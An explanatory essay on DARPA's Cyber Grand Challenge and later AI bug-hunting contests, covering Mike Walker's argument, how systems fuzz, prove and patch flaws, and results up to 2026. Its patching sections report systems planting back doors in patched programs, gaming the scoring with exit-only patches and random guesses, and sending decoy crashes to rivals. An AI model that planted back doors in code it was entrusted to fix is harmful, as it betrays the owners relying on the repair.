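# Mike Walker's argument for machine-speed autonomous cyber defense

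## What did Mike Walker argue, and on what grounds?

Mike Walker is a computer security researcher who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between self-directed hacking machines. The US defense research agency DARPA launched the contest in 2013 and held the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Walker used the contest to argue that people find and fix software mistakes too slowly to keep attackers out, so machines must take over the whole job. He and DARPA called the goal "machine speed", which means finding and fixing mistakes in seconds or minutes, without waiting for a person.

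A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make it do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is an input or program that uses a flaw to break into or control a system. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw or blocks its use. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. Antivirus products help little against zero-days because they mostly recognise attacks that somebody has already seen and described.

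Walker's own background is in attack. He worked on red teams, which break into an organisation's systems with its permission to show where they are weak, and some of his teams tested American financial and energy infrastructure. He also played in, designed and coached for capture the flag, a hacking contest in which teams defend their own software and attack that of their rivals. He joined DARPA as a program manager in January 2013, according to the biography that accompanies Walker's *Machine vs. Machine*, a conference talk from August 2015. He now works at Microsoft Research, where his projects, according to the staff page Microsoft Research's *Mike Walker*, include a prototype that inspects the memory of cloud computers for signs of intruders. The page for a November 2026 podcast, Microsoft Research's *Learn the rules* (2026), lists him as a research manager. (Steven H. Walker, DARPA's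 acting director in 2017, is a different man.)

### The argument

Walker made his case in pieces, in press statements, talks and testimony from 2013 to 2016. In order, the steps are these:

1. Repair is manual. "The comprehension and reaction to unknown flaws is entirely manual today," Walker told reporters in July 2016, as MIT Technology Review's *DARPA Hopes Automation Can Create the Perfect Hacker* reported. In the contest's rules, DARPA (2014) had called the work "an artisan process" that often keeps skilled analysts on one problem for weeks or months.
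2. It takes about a year. A hole in software "will work for about a year before it's discovered by defenders", Walker said in a *60 Minutes* interview that Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Professor To Compete in Computer Vs. Computer Hacking* quoted ahead of the contest.
3. Experts are too few to examine all software. In September 2016 Walker testified that few people can audit code at a very high level and that "none possess the endurance, scale, or speed" to audit the millions of lines in a major project, according to the minutes of the Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity (2016), a body that advised President Obama.
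4. Attackers therefore hold a lasting advantage. Walker spoke of "the inherent advantage they enjoy today" in DARPA's *Top Teams' Automated Cybersecurity Systems Preparing for Final Face-off* (2016), three weeks before the final, and used the same words after it, in a statement from DARPA (2016).
5. Only automation can remove it. "The only effective approach", Walker said in a June 2014 release from DARPA, was a shift to "fully automated systems".

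Walker did not quantify the shortage of experts, and his argument does not really depend on its size. Rick Geritz, who runs a cybersecurity education company, proposed on the same panel to close the skills gap by teaching more students. On Walker's account that would help too little, because even the best auditor tires and reads slowly. A large enough team could divide up the code, but Walker also told the Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity that this kind of testing is "incredibly expensive", so the limit is ultimately cost.

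Walker also saw the attackers' advantage as one of cost. "It is incredibly cheap to break into incredibly expensive software," he told the commissioners. His example was Pwn2Own, an annual contest whose organisers had offered $200,000 to anyone who could break into any of four fully patched web browsers. Contestants broke into all four. An exploit bought at that price works against any number of targets until somebody discovers the flaw, so using it on 100 targets costs $2,000 a target. Walker wanted to make the $200,000 "a one-time use". The first attack would expose the flaw, a machine would patch it, and the attacker would need to find or buy another. Break-ins would continue under this plan, but each exploit would work only once, provided the patch reached the other 99 targets before the attacker did.

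Lee, one of the commissioners, said that attackers would have the same technology and asked whether the economic argument would still hold. The minutes give Walker's answer as "The democratization of the technology favors the status quo", followed by a remark that one such machine, The Mechanical Phish, was already open source. Read literally, this is a concession, since Walker wanted to overturn the status quo. But the minutes are rough, and he may have said the reverse. An earlier passage has him saying "I was able to feel the patch", when he almost certainly said that a machine was able to "field" it. Either way, the recorded answer contains no reason why defenders would gain more than attackers from the same tools.

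The word "only" in the 2014 statement is the weakest part of the argument. People are slow and expensive, which is a reason to want automation, but it does not rule out other remedies. Walker himself described one to the commission, which was to prove that software has no flaws, so that it needs no fast repair. A DARPA project had done this mathematically for programs of about 50,000 lines, which he said was far too small for a desktop computer but enough for a pacemaker or a car.

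Analysts already used automated aids in 2016, but Walker wanted machines to be responsible for the entire cycle, including deciding when to release a patch. "If the solution breaks, it's the machine's responsibility to fix it," he told CyberScoop. Automating every step matters because if one step waits a day for a person's approval, the whole cycle takes at least a day, however fast the other steps are.

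### Where the year comes from

At the July 2016 briefing, Walker split the year into two parts. He said intruders can use an unknown flaw for an average of 312 days before anyone else discovers it, and the software's maker then takes a median of 24 days to produce a patch, for a total of 336 days. He added that both times were falling.

The 312 days come from *Before We Knew It* (2012), by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, researchers at the antivirus company Symantec. Nobody can count zero-day attacks while they are still secret, so they started with flaws that had become public and used Symantec's descriptions of known viruses to identify malicious files that exploited each one. Then they searched a log of downloads on 11 million computers for the earliest appearance of those files. If a file appeared before its flaw became public, they had found a zero-day attack, and the gap between the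 two dates was the attack's length.

They found 18 such flaws. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months, with a mean of 312 days and a median of 8 months.

Eighteen flaws, all disclosed between 2008 and 2011, are weak evidence for a claim about software in general. In a follow-up article, *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), Bilge and Dumitras noted that Symantec's analysts had listed 43 zero-days over the same years and that their own method missed about eight known ones a year, including attacks through web pages. Fifteen of the 18 flaws hit fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, so the long period of secrecy that Walker described applies mainly to exploits that attackers use sparingly. However, Dumitraș pointed out in *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* that the log shows only the first use that reached a monitored computer, so the true durations may be longer.

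The 24-day figure is harder to verify. Walker called it a median in July 2016, but in September he told the commission that it was an average and dated it to 2010. He named no study either time, so the sample size and the vendors and flaws covered are unknown.

Written out in full, the time for which a flaw stays useful to attackers is

time until discovery + time to produce a patch + deployment delay

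where deployment delay is the time between the release of a patch and its installation on the machines that need it. Walker's sum is 312 + 24, with nothing for the last term. There are three problems with it.

- A mean and a median do not add up to anything. The mean of a total is the sum of the means of its parts, but medians follow no such rule, and a mean plus a median is in general neither the mean nor the median of the total. The choice matters here because a few very long attacks pull the mean up. With the 8-month median in place of the 312 days, the total is nearer nine months than a year (though adding two medians is not sound either).
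- The two periods probably overlap. Bilge and Dumitras stopped their clock when a flaw became public, which is often later than the day the vendor learned of it. Vendors usually release the patch on the day of disclosure or shortly after, so much of the patching time may already sit inside the 312 days. DARPA's own July 2016 release put discovery and patching together at 10 months.
- Deployment delay is missing. Bilge and Dumitras wrote that a flaw stops being a threat only when deployment is complete. They also found that attacks on their 18 flaws multiplied after disclosure, in the extreme case 100,000-fold, so the missing period is a busy one.

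Walker had included deployment in 2014, when he described a process in which experts identify attacks, write corrections and "distribute those correctives to users everywhere". He said the whole process could take months.

The first two problems hardly matter to his main point, because eight months and twelve months are both far too long when the target is minutes. The missing term, deployment delay, is more serious. If machines cut discovery and patching to a few minutes each, almost all the remaining exposure comes from deployment delay, and the gain depends on whether machines can shorten that too.

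### How strongly he put it

Walker was much more confident in some statements than in others. In October 2013, when DARPA (2013) announced the contest, he said that with automatic repair the term for a new attack "may change from zero-day to zero-second". In the same statement he said that patching a newly discovered flaw took days. That is consistent with the later figure of about a year, because the days were counted only from when defenders knew of the flaw.

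Walker put the claim most strongly in June 2014, when he called full automation the only effective approach to "today's" attacks and spoke of neutralizing them "instantly". He was much more modest in the abstract of his August 2015 talk, where he wrote that the technology "may someday" overturn the attackers' dominance, but that the first generation of machines would not be able to compete meaningfully with expert analysts or defend production networks, the ones that organisations rely on for real work. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that no effective defense of real networks against the attacks of 2014 existed yet.

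In July 2016, three weeks before the final, Walker told DARPA's press office that nobody yet knew whether autonomy in this kind of reasoning "makes conceptual sense". He did not expect any machine to beat people at DEF CON, the Las Vegas hacker convention where the winning machine was due to enter the capture-the-flag tournament. After the final, he said the contest had given "clear proof of principle". In September he told the commission that one machine had found a new flaw and used it to take data from a rival, which then diagnosed and patched the flaw, all within 15 minutes. But he stressed that this took place in a very simplified setting, and when a commissioner asked about accuracy, he replied that the best experts still beat the best machines. He said security had not had its "Deep Blue" moment, referring to the chess computer that defeated the human champion.

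A few weeks later, Walker asked the audience at the O'Reilly Security conference in New York to imagine managing a network and receiving a text message from the machine that guards it, Knefel reported in *DARPA's Automated Bug Hunter Could Revolutionize Cybersecurity*. In the message, the machine reports that it has detected a zero-day that somebody used to break into a workstation. It adds, "I wrote and deployed a patch in 20 seconds," and asks the manager to come and help. Walker said of this scenario, "I believe it is coming."

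In Walker's scenario, the machine belongs to the network's owner rather than the vendor and installs its own patch, a detail his arithmetic leaves out. This eliminates both the 24-day wait for the vendor and the deployment delay on that network. But the attacker has already broken into one workstation, and a neighbouring network is no safer unless it has its own machine or accepts the patch from this one. Walker also gave no date for his prediction.

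Throughout these years, Walker compared the contest with DARPA's races for driverless vehicles. In 2013 he called the races "the dawn of the self-driving car revolution" and said he intended the same for security. In 2015 he excused weak prototypes by pointing out that the vehicles in the 2004 race had not been ready for the highway either. In New York he singled out Beer Bottle Pass in Nevada, where a mountainside blocked the vehicles' satellite navigation in 2005 and they had to find the way on their own. In his view, that was when technologists began to believe that AI would someday drive people around, and he presented the Cyber Grand Challenge as the same moment for security.

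The comparison with self-driving cars is fair in one respect, since poor early machines don't prove that later ones will be poor. But it doesn't support the prediction that defenders will come out ahead, because an attacker studies the defense and adapts, while a mountain road doesn't change in response to a car. Walker knew this. In July 2016 he said that full autonomy for cars was by then only a matter of technical progress, while the idea of full autonomy for cyber defense was still in question, and he compared cyber defense to the Wright brothers' first flight instead. In September he told the commission that the adversary of software is "the human mind".

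### Measuring how weak software is

Walker also made the commission an argument about markets, which has had less attention than the 20-second patch and may be the stronger of the two. In his written evidence, in the Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity's *Panelist and Speaker Statements* (2016), he blamed most large breaches on "a structural failure of software", rather than on the design of the internet, careless users or a lack of demand for security. He argued that customers want safe products but cannot tell which ones are safe, so a company that spends more on safety gains nothing from it. Until buyers can measure the weakness of software, he wrote, the market has no way to "find and fund a more secure approach".

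When he spoke, Walker gave the example of a couple in Cincinnati who woke in 2014 to a stranger's voice shouting at their baby through an internet-connected monitor. He asked the commissioners what testing and what list of known flaws should have come with the monitor. He contrasted software with buildings. The US standards institute NIST has studied for decades how house fires start and spread, and building codes reflect what it learned. Software has no comparable body of knowledge about how it fails.

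Walker argued that a checklist cannot supply the measurement and that somebody has to search the program exhaustively for flaws. In 2016 companies paid for such searches mainly through bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. He wrote that automation might "democratize" the work and give everyone a test that others could repeat. He pointed to Mayhem, a Carnegie Mellon University system that had found and proved 13,000 flaws in the Linux operating system, and to automated searches that Microsoft and Google ran on their own products before release. He looked ahead to ratings, insurance priced by measured risk, and a label on the box. He thought a label listing a product's standard built-in protections was already feasible, but one listing the flaws a machine had found in it was "more of a future technology".

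A machine that checks products for flaws before they go on sale does not need to work faster than attackers. It could take a month to examine a baby monitor, and the fix would still ship with the product, with no deployment delay. Walker himself said that the best time to use knowledge of a flaw is during development.

A search can count only the flaws it finds. When the commissioner Lin asked what share of flaws the machines had caught, Walker answered that "you can only speak to the percentage you know about". A clean result may mean that the software is sound or that the machine is not very good at finding flaws, and a buyer who reads the label cannot tell which. The rating is only as reliable as the search behind it, and by Walker's account, the best human experts were still better at searching than the machines in 2016.

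## How can a machine find, prove and patch a flaw without help?

A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds, proves and patches flaws in other software without human help. When DARPA launched the Cyber Grand Challenge, it asked for systems that could reason about flaws, write patches and deploy them on a network in real time. Such a system must also decide whether to install each patch, because a patch can slow a program down or break it.

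Seven systems reached the 2016 final. Mayhem, which grew out of the Carnegie Mellon research system of the same name, won. The others included Mechanical Phish, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Xandra, from the University of Virginia and the company GrammaTech. DARPA gave the finalists compiled programs, the form that a processor runs, without the source code that people write. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system made for the contest, which offered them only seven basic services and no files. Team Shellphish (2017) wrote in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that many members of the Mechanical Phish team thought this simplicity did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the day.

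Newer systems also use language models, which can flag suspicious source code, write inputs that demonstrate a flaw, draft patches and review them before the system picks one. According to DARPA, the teams in the AI Cyber Challenge, the later contest for such systems, agreed to release theirs as open source after the 2025 final.

### Finding the flaw

Suppose a program receives messages over a network. If the first four bytes of a message match a fixed value, the program copies the message into a 16-byte space in memory without checking its length. A longer message overwrites the memory next to that space. To trigger the flaw, a machine has to send a message that starts with the right four bytes and is longer than 16 bytes.

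Fuzzing means running a program on many inputs and watching for a crash. If the program checks for one specific four-byte value, blind guessing needs about 4.3 billion tries on average, because four bytes can take about that many values. At 1,000 tries a second, that takes about 50 days, and the final lasted about 10 hours. A thousand processors, each working at that rate, would need 72 minutes, but more than half a million years if the program checked eight bytes.

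Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, like *x* in algebra. It follows the program instruction by instruction and records the condition the input must meet at each branch. A solver then finds an input that meets all the conditions on the way to a chosen branch. In the example, the condition is that the first four bytes equal the fixed value, so the solver takes the value directly from the condition. In Vamosi's podcast *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, one of Mayhem's builders compared fuzzing to guessing an answer quickly and symbolic execution to solving the equation.

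Symbolic execution is hard to scale because a program can have too many paths to follow. Each branch can double the number of paths, so 30 branches in a row can produce more than a billion, and following even one path is slow.

Fuzzers can also do much better than blind guessing. All seven finalists used American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a free fuzzer that records which parts of the program each input reaches. It keeps the inputs that reach new code and alters them to make more. If the example program checked its four bytes one at a time, each correct byte would lead to new code, and AFL could find the bytes separately. That would take about 256 tries a byte, or roughly a thousand in all, if AFL changed only the byte being checked. But if the program compares all four bytes at once, an input with three correct bytes gets no further than one with none, so the feedback doesn't help AFL find them.

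Real systems therefore combine the two methods. In Driller, the tool inside Mechanical Phish, symbolic execution retraces only the inputs that AFL has kept. It looks for branches that no input has yet taken, solves for an input that takes one, and passes that input back to AFL. In the example, AFL would quickly produce messages that fail the check, the solver would supply the four bytes, and AFL would lengthen the message until the program crashed. *Driller* (2016) reports that the tool, tested on 126 programs from the contest's qualifying event, found as many flaws as the top-scoring team in the same time.

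David Brumley, Mayhem's maker, reported in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018) that Mayhem found 67% of its flaws by fuzzing and 33% by symbolic execution. These figures understate the contribution of symbolic execution. Brumley explained that it often reached a promising part of the program and passed it to the fuzzer, and the flaw the fuzzer then found was counted under fuzzing.

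*A League of Extraordinary Machines* (Davidson, 2017) reports that Xandra's team gave 80% of the machine's computing power to offense, 10% to defense and the rest to management.

### Proving it

A crash does not show that an outsider can do anything worse than stop the program. Some tools inspect code without running it and warn of places where a flaw might be. These warnings show even less than a crash does, and each one has to be checked by an expert, the scarce resource Walker wanted to do without.

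Walker therefore required proof. He said in July 2016 that the machines had to "gain very specific control of software" and demonstrate it to a DARPA referee, though they did not have to write full exploits. The referee was a program. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), by the contest's scoring designers, explains that there were too many submissions for human experts to judge, so every measure had to be one that a computer could check. The original Mayhem, described in *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues), had already provided proof by attaching a working exploit to every report, so that the recipient could be sure the flaw was real and mattered for security.

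In the qualifying event of June 2015 any crash counted as proof. For the final, DARPA accepted only two kinds of demonstration:

- Control of the program. The machine had to make the program crash with two of the processor's internal values set to numbers agreed with the referee beforehand. One of the two determines which instruction runs next, so this stood for an attack in which the intruder runs code of their own. The machine had to control at least 20 bits of each value. A random crash would match by luck about once in a trillion times.
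- A leak of its memory. Each program held a page of 4,096 random bytes, which changed every time the program started. The machine had to extract any four consecutive bytes, which stood for the theft of a secret such as a password.

The test for leaks was easier to pass by luck, since a random guess had about one chance in a million of being right. Price and colleagues reported that one team submitted random guesses whenever it had nothing better, and that one guess was right.

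Leaks are also harder to notice than crashes, because a program can reveal its memory and keep running normally. Team Shellphish wrote a separate component to trace whether any of the secret bytes had reached a program's output. Mechanical Phish identified exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs in the final but generated only 15 exploits from them. The team attributed part of that gap to a mistake in its own code and most of the rest to scheduling faults, so the gap is not a fair measure of how hard it is to prove a flaw.

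### Patching it

A point patch repairs one flaw. In the example, it adds a length check just before the copy, so the program refuses any message longer than 16 bytes. The check is only a few instructions long, but to add it the machine has to find the copy and work out the size of the space from compiled code, which no longer contains the programmer's names and comments.

The machine also has to choose what the program does with a message that is too long. The program could reject it, cut it to 16 bytes or shut down, and the compiled code may not show which the owner would want. At least one team in the qualifying event took the crudest option, with a machine that replaced the crashing instruction with one that made the program exit. Team Shellphish found that the referee gave points for this as a defense.

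Generic armoring adds protective checks throughout a program, so nobody has to find the flaw first. Mechanical Phish, for instance, scrambled the stored addresses where a program resumes after finishing a subtask. In the example, a long message would still spill over, but an intruder who overwrote one of those addresses could no longer use it to redirect the program. The program would probably crash instead, which is better than a break-in.

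Before the final, Walker said that armoring is spread all over the program and slows it down, while a point patch fixes a specific flaw very quickly but takes a lot of expertise to write. He was most excited to see which mix of the two the machines would choose. In the qualifying event he had seen "very effective point patching written by an expert system", which he counted among the most convincing results when DARPA was deciding whether to continue to the contest's second year.

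Mayhem armored a program first and then, as Brumley described, added safety checks where it had found flaws. Mechanical Phish used only armoring in the final, because its team had too few people to finish the point patches and feared replacing the same program too often.

DARPA wanted to favor point patches, so it penalized extra memory and running time. But the programs were so small that one extra page of memory could ruin a score, so the organisers padded each program with unneeded data and computation. Price and colleagues wrote that teams discovered they could remove the padding and use the freed memory and time for general defenses. Mechanical Phish also sped up code that DARPA had compiled without the usual optimizations, and its patched programs often ran as fast as the originals. Ordinary software has no such padding and has usually been optimized already, so Walker's warning about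 speed probably still holds outside the contest.

A machine must also check that its patch has not broken the program. Mayhem started generating tests as soon as a program arrived. It replayed them against several candidate patches, compared function and speed, and kept the best patch. Such tests can reveal damage only on the inputs they include. In rehearsals, fewer than 2% of Mechanical Phish's patches broke a program or slowed it too much, so Team Shellphish dropped thorough testing for the final. In that round, Mechanical Phish patched 78 of the 82 programs and had to withdraw 17 patches, 10 because they broke the program and 7 because they made it too slow.

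Some of the patches also contained deliberate new holes. Every team could download its rivals' patched programs so that nobody could hide a weak repair, but the access also let teams copy each other's work. Mechanical Phish therefore put a back door, a hidden way in for its own use, into every patched program it fielded. Several other teams did something similar, though no machine adopted a rival's program with a back door.

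### Deciding whether to install it

DARPA divided the final into rounds of at least five minutes. In each round, every program that a machine was defending earned

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 for a broken program to 1 for a perfect one. It was the lower of two scores, one for function and one for performance, and the first 5% of slowdown carried no penalty. Security was 2 if no rival proved a flaw in the program during the round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the machine successfully attacked through that program. A perfect round scored 400 points, while a machine that did nothing got 200, or 100 if a rival exploited its copy of the program.

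Installing a patch took the program out of service for one round. Availability and the score both fell to 0, because the formula multiplies its terms. Price and colleagues wanted to imitate real organisations, where downtime is costly and managers rarely tolerate it.

A simplified example shows the tradeoff the machine faced. Suppose the unpatched program earns 1 point in each round that nobody exploits it, and 20 rounds remain. Patching loses 1 point to downtime and 0.05 points a round because the patch slows the program, for a total of 1 + 20 × 0.05 = 2 points. If rivals exploit the unpatched program, it loses 0.5 points a round, or 10 points over the 20 rounds. If the probability of this is *p*, the expected loss from not patching is 10*p*. Patching is worthwhile only if 10*p* is more than 2, so the chance of being exploited must exceed 20%.

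The official formula gives almost the same answer. An exploited round is worth half a clean one, as in the simplified case, but the slowdown doesn't lower the score during the round of downtime, when the score is already 0. A patched program therefore earns 19 × 0.95 = 18.05 points, an unpatched one earns 20 − 10*p*, and the two are equal at *p* = 19.5%. Successful attacks on rivals multiply both scores by the same factor, so they don't change the threshold.

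With *N* rounds left, the threshold is 0.1 + 1.9/*N*. It rises to 29% with 10 rounds left, and with two left the patch is not worth deploying even if an attack is certain. These figures hold only if the patch works. If it has only a 50% chance of stopping the attack, the threshold for 20 rounds rises to about 36%.

In the final, the machines proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 programs, and each team had break-ins on 12 to 18 of its own copies, or 15 to 22%. The average risk was close to the threshold in the simplified case, so a machine could gain from patching only if it could tell which programs were in danger.

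Mechanical Phish patched every program because its team, Shellphish, had guessed that rivals would exploit about 70% of them. Shellphish later worked out that the machine had lost about 17,000 points to the resulting downtime. Never patching would have earned 12,613 points more than it actually scored, and patching a program only after using its flaw to attack rivals would have put the team in first place. The reason to patch at that point is that a rival may copy an attack once it has seen it.

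In *the only winning move*, the blogger fuzyll (2016) estimated that a machine that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points and come third. Team Shellphish's estimate was 255,678, also enough for third place. It is lower because the team assumed that once anybody had exploited a program, the idle machine would lose points for it in every later round. Both estimates may be too high, since some attacks may have failed only because the rivals had patched their programs.

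Mayhem patched more selectively, fixing just 10 programs, though it was also out of action for much of the second half. It estimated the danger from indirect signs. Its team reasoned that if Mayhem found a flaw within seconds of receiving a program, the other machines would find it too, so a patch was worth the downtime. If a patch slowed the program by more than 5%, keeping the flawed original could be better. Mayhem's team captain told Vamosi that when the machine could crash a program but not exploit it, it sent the crash to its rivals anyway, so that they might waste a round on a patch.

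Price and colleagues concluded that the machines would have scored higher by waiting for a successful attack before patching. Waiting makes sense in the contest, where a break-in loses a machine half its points for a round and the next round starts afresh, but it is bad advice for an organisation that cannot get stolen data back.

Walker wanted machines to "make their own risk-equity decisions about when to field a patch". In the contest, they estimated the chance of an attack, but DARPA had already fixed how many points they would lose for a break-in or downtime. Owners of real systems would have to set those values themselves, and the decision to patch depends heavily on them. If a break-in in the simplified case lost 5 points a round instead of 0.5, the machine should install the same patch at a risk of just 2%.

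## Have machines done what Walker said they could?

By late 2026, machines were finding unknown flaws in real software faster than people could handle the reports, and could often prove the flaws were real. They also wrote many working patches, but people still decided which ones to accept. Walker had wanted machines to do the whole job alone, in minutes or seconds. The tests since 2015 each covered a different part of that job, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

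### The 2015 qualifier

In the June 2015 qualifying event, DARPA sent 131 programs that no team had seen before to the machines of 28 teams at the same time. The machines had 24 hours to return proofs of flaws and patched versions. DARPA knew of 590 flaws in the programs, and Walker said in July 2016 that the machines had mitigated every one.

Walker reached 100% by combining the best solutions from all the competitors, and he said no single machine came close. The owner of one machine could not get that pooled result, and even someone with all 28 would still have to work out which patch was best. DARPA could do that because it already knew where the flaws were. The term "mitigated" was also generous, since the referee gave credit for patches that simply made a program exit.

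Walker added that "individually" the machines had succeeded on 73% of the programs. The programs had four or five known flaws each on average, and a machine succeeded on a program if it proved just one of them, which at this stage meant causing a crash. Despite the word "individually", this is probably another pooled figure. It comes to about 96 programs, and all 28 machines together found flaws in only 99, so a single machine is unlikely to have reached 96 alone.

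That leaves 32 programs in which no machine found anything. Unless all 32 were sound, some of the 590 flaws fell to generic armoring.

### The 2016 final

The seven finalists ran on identical computers, each with about 1,000 processor cores. Their makers had to disconnect from them the day before the contest, which was designed to last 95 rounds. Mayhem won $2 million, Xandra $1 million and Mechanical Phish $750,000, according to DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016).

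In the final, the machines proved flaws in 24% of the programs, compared with 76% in the qualifier. The stricter standard of proof probably explains much of the drop, though the programs were new and the machines now had to attack and defend as well. Both fuzyll and Team Shellphish estimated that an idle machine would have come third. If they were right, only Mayhem and Xandra did better than a machine that did nothing.

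Mayhem won even though it stopped working partway through. It normally sent network traffic in every round, if only to confuse its rivals, so its makers knew something was wrong when the traffic stopped. From outside, they could check only its temperature and its power use, which was still high. They asked DARPA to restart it. The organisers paused the game, found no fault in their own equipment and refused. In a recording included in Vamosi's podcast, Walker explained that the rule of full autonomy left the organisers no choice, and "sometimes that means autonomous systems fail".

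The team never established the cause. Mayhem had been sending updates for rounds that were already over. One member suspected that a failing disk had slowed Mayhem's database until unprocessed data piled up. Another pointed out that no rehearsal had lasted as long as the final. He said that outside a contest, engineers would have diagnosed and fixed such a fault in the normal way.

By round 60 Mayhem led by about 10,000 points, and it lost little of that lead while idle. Its rivals exploited few programs, and its unpatched programs lost no points to downtime or slower running. Its captain thought the idleness also helped by leaving rivals no new Mayhem exploits to study. The victory is therefore good evidence of how well Mayhem attacked and defended early on, but it is weak evidence that such a machine can be left alone. On a real network, a defender that stalls for hours leaves every new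 flaw open, and a person has to notice that it has stalled.

Mayhem went on to play in the DEF CON capture-the-flag tournament, where it finished last of 15 entrants. The other 14 were human teams.

The main limit on all these results is that they come from DECREE, the simplified operating system. DARPA invented it partly to stop teams from using tools they already had, and one of Mayhem's builders thought DARPA wanted to reward good search methods over patient work on the quirks of Linux. According to *DARPA*, a Department of War news article on the event, Walker said at the award ceremony that the machines worked only on this system and used "a huge amount of computing power" on small example services. He said the flaws were less complex than real ones and that the machines needed much more engineering before they could guard real networks.

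Walker concluded that the final gave "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible". "Machine-speed" is fair for DECREE, but "scalable" went beyond the evidence because nobody had yet tried the machines on anything large.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest used real software. In the final of August 2025, seven cyber reasoning systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on code from 24 open-source projects. The largest was Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, with 4.9 million lines. The systems had the source code, unlike the machines in the 2016 contest. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, contrasts the real software with the "contrived computer architecture" of that contest. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

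The organisers wrote most of the flaws and modelled them on old ones, so that a language model could not just recall a published fix. A proof was an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave, which is closer to the standard of the 2015 qualifier than to the standard of the 2016 final. The systems earned up to 6 points for a patch and up to 2 for a proof, and they did not attack one another.

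DARPA planted 70 flaws, and the teams together found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%), according to a podcast, DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025). They also found 18 zero-days and patched 11. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the final by competitors and organisers, instead counts 63 planted flaws and 25 zero-days, 12 of which the teams patched. The difference in planted flaws may come from five projects that the organisers did not score. Those projects lacked harnesses, the small programs that feed test inputs into the code. The scored projects came with harnesses, so the systems did not have to write their own.

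These totals are pooled, like Walker's 100%, and the results of individual systems were lower. Team Atlanta's Atlantis, the winner, submitted 34 reports that correctly paired a proof with a working patch. Buttercup, from the security company Trail of Bits, came second with 19.

The zero-days are closer to Walker's problem than the planted flaws, because nobody had put them in the code for a machine to find. But nobody knows how many more the code contained, so the machines' success rate at finding them is unknown. People handled the last step, reporting the flaws privately to each project's maintainers.

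Kathleen Fisher, who headed the DARPA office responsible, said that a patch took 45 minutes on average and a successful task cost about $152. Walker had put the vendor's share of the delay at 24 days, or 768 times as long, but that time would normally include review and release. The cost of repairing a flaw may differ from $152 because the systems earned points for several kinds of work, including judging whether a warning from another tool was correct, and one repair may have involved more than one task.

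Breakdowns decided much of the ranking, as they nearly had in 2016. Buttercup and the third-placed system, from the company Theori, were competitive early on and then almost stopped scoring. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Wireshark's compiled test programs, which needed about a terabyte, filled both systems' disks. The computer that assigned the last-placed system's work ran out of memory after the system sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Even Atlantis failed silently on every challenge from one Java project. The earlier machines avoided most of these problems because DECREE's programs were small and uniform.

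The researchers tried standard tools on the planted flaws under ideal conditions to see how hard the flaws were to find and fix. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63, with 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, correctly patched 33 when it received the proofs. A system that applied such tools reliably would have finished in the top three. The language models still helped, as the competitors found 22 planted flaws that fuzzing had missed, 15 of them in challenges where the system could see which code had just changed. Some of these flaws lay behind conditions that defeat a fuzzer, such as compressed data or a strict file format.

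Patches were harder to judge than proofs. Experts read patches that had passed every automatic check: the program compiled, the crash was gone and the tests passed. Even so, 38% of Claude Code's patches and 46% of a simpler agent's were wrong. Some stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions but left its cause in place. One stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The two top-ranked systems did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. At the lower rate, about one in six, an owner who let a machine install 60 patches without review would get about 10 bad ones, though a bad patch may still block the known attack.

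Zhang and colleagues note that much stronger models appeared in early 2026, so these error rates are probably out of date. A referee program can confirm a crash, but a patch is still hard to check because tests can confirm only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

Walker's later work met a similar difficulty. Project Ire, a Microsoft prototype from 2025, judges whether a file is malicious without information about its origin, but does not patch flaws. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* explains that no program can check such a verdict, so the system records its evidence for experts to review. On nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools could not classify, 89% of the files it called malicious were malicious, but it caught only 26% of the malicious files. On a public set of Windows drivers, it caught 83% of the malicious ones.

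### The Linux kernel in 2026

By late 2026, the main testing ground was the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, had become a vice president at Microsoft. That October, his *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research* (Kim, 2026) described how Microsoft's FORGE Lab was extending its work from Windows to the Linux kernel.

The lab's results followed in November. Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, counted 59 reports to the kernel's developers, 33 official vulnerability identifiers and 38 fixes that the developers had merged. For eight flaws, the lab demonstrated an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine (root access).

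The lab's researchers used an AI system codenamed MDASH to investigate the kernel. People did at least the final step, because a fix enters the kernel only when a maintainer accepts it. The title of Friesen (2026), *An AI bug hunt leaves months of work for the security team*, suggests that people also had a good deal to do before that. MDASH, the lab and the maintainers therefore produced the 38 merged fixes together, and we cannot tell from that number how many patches a machine could have completed alone.

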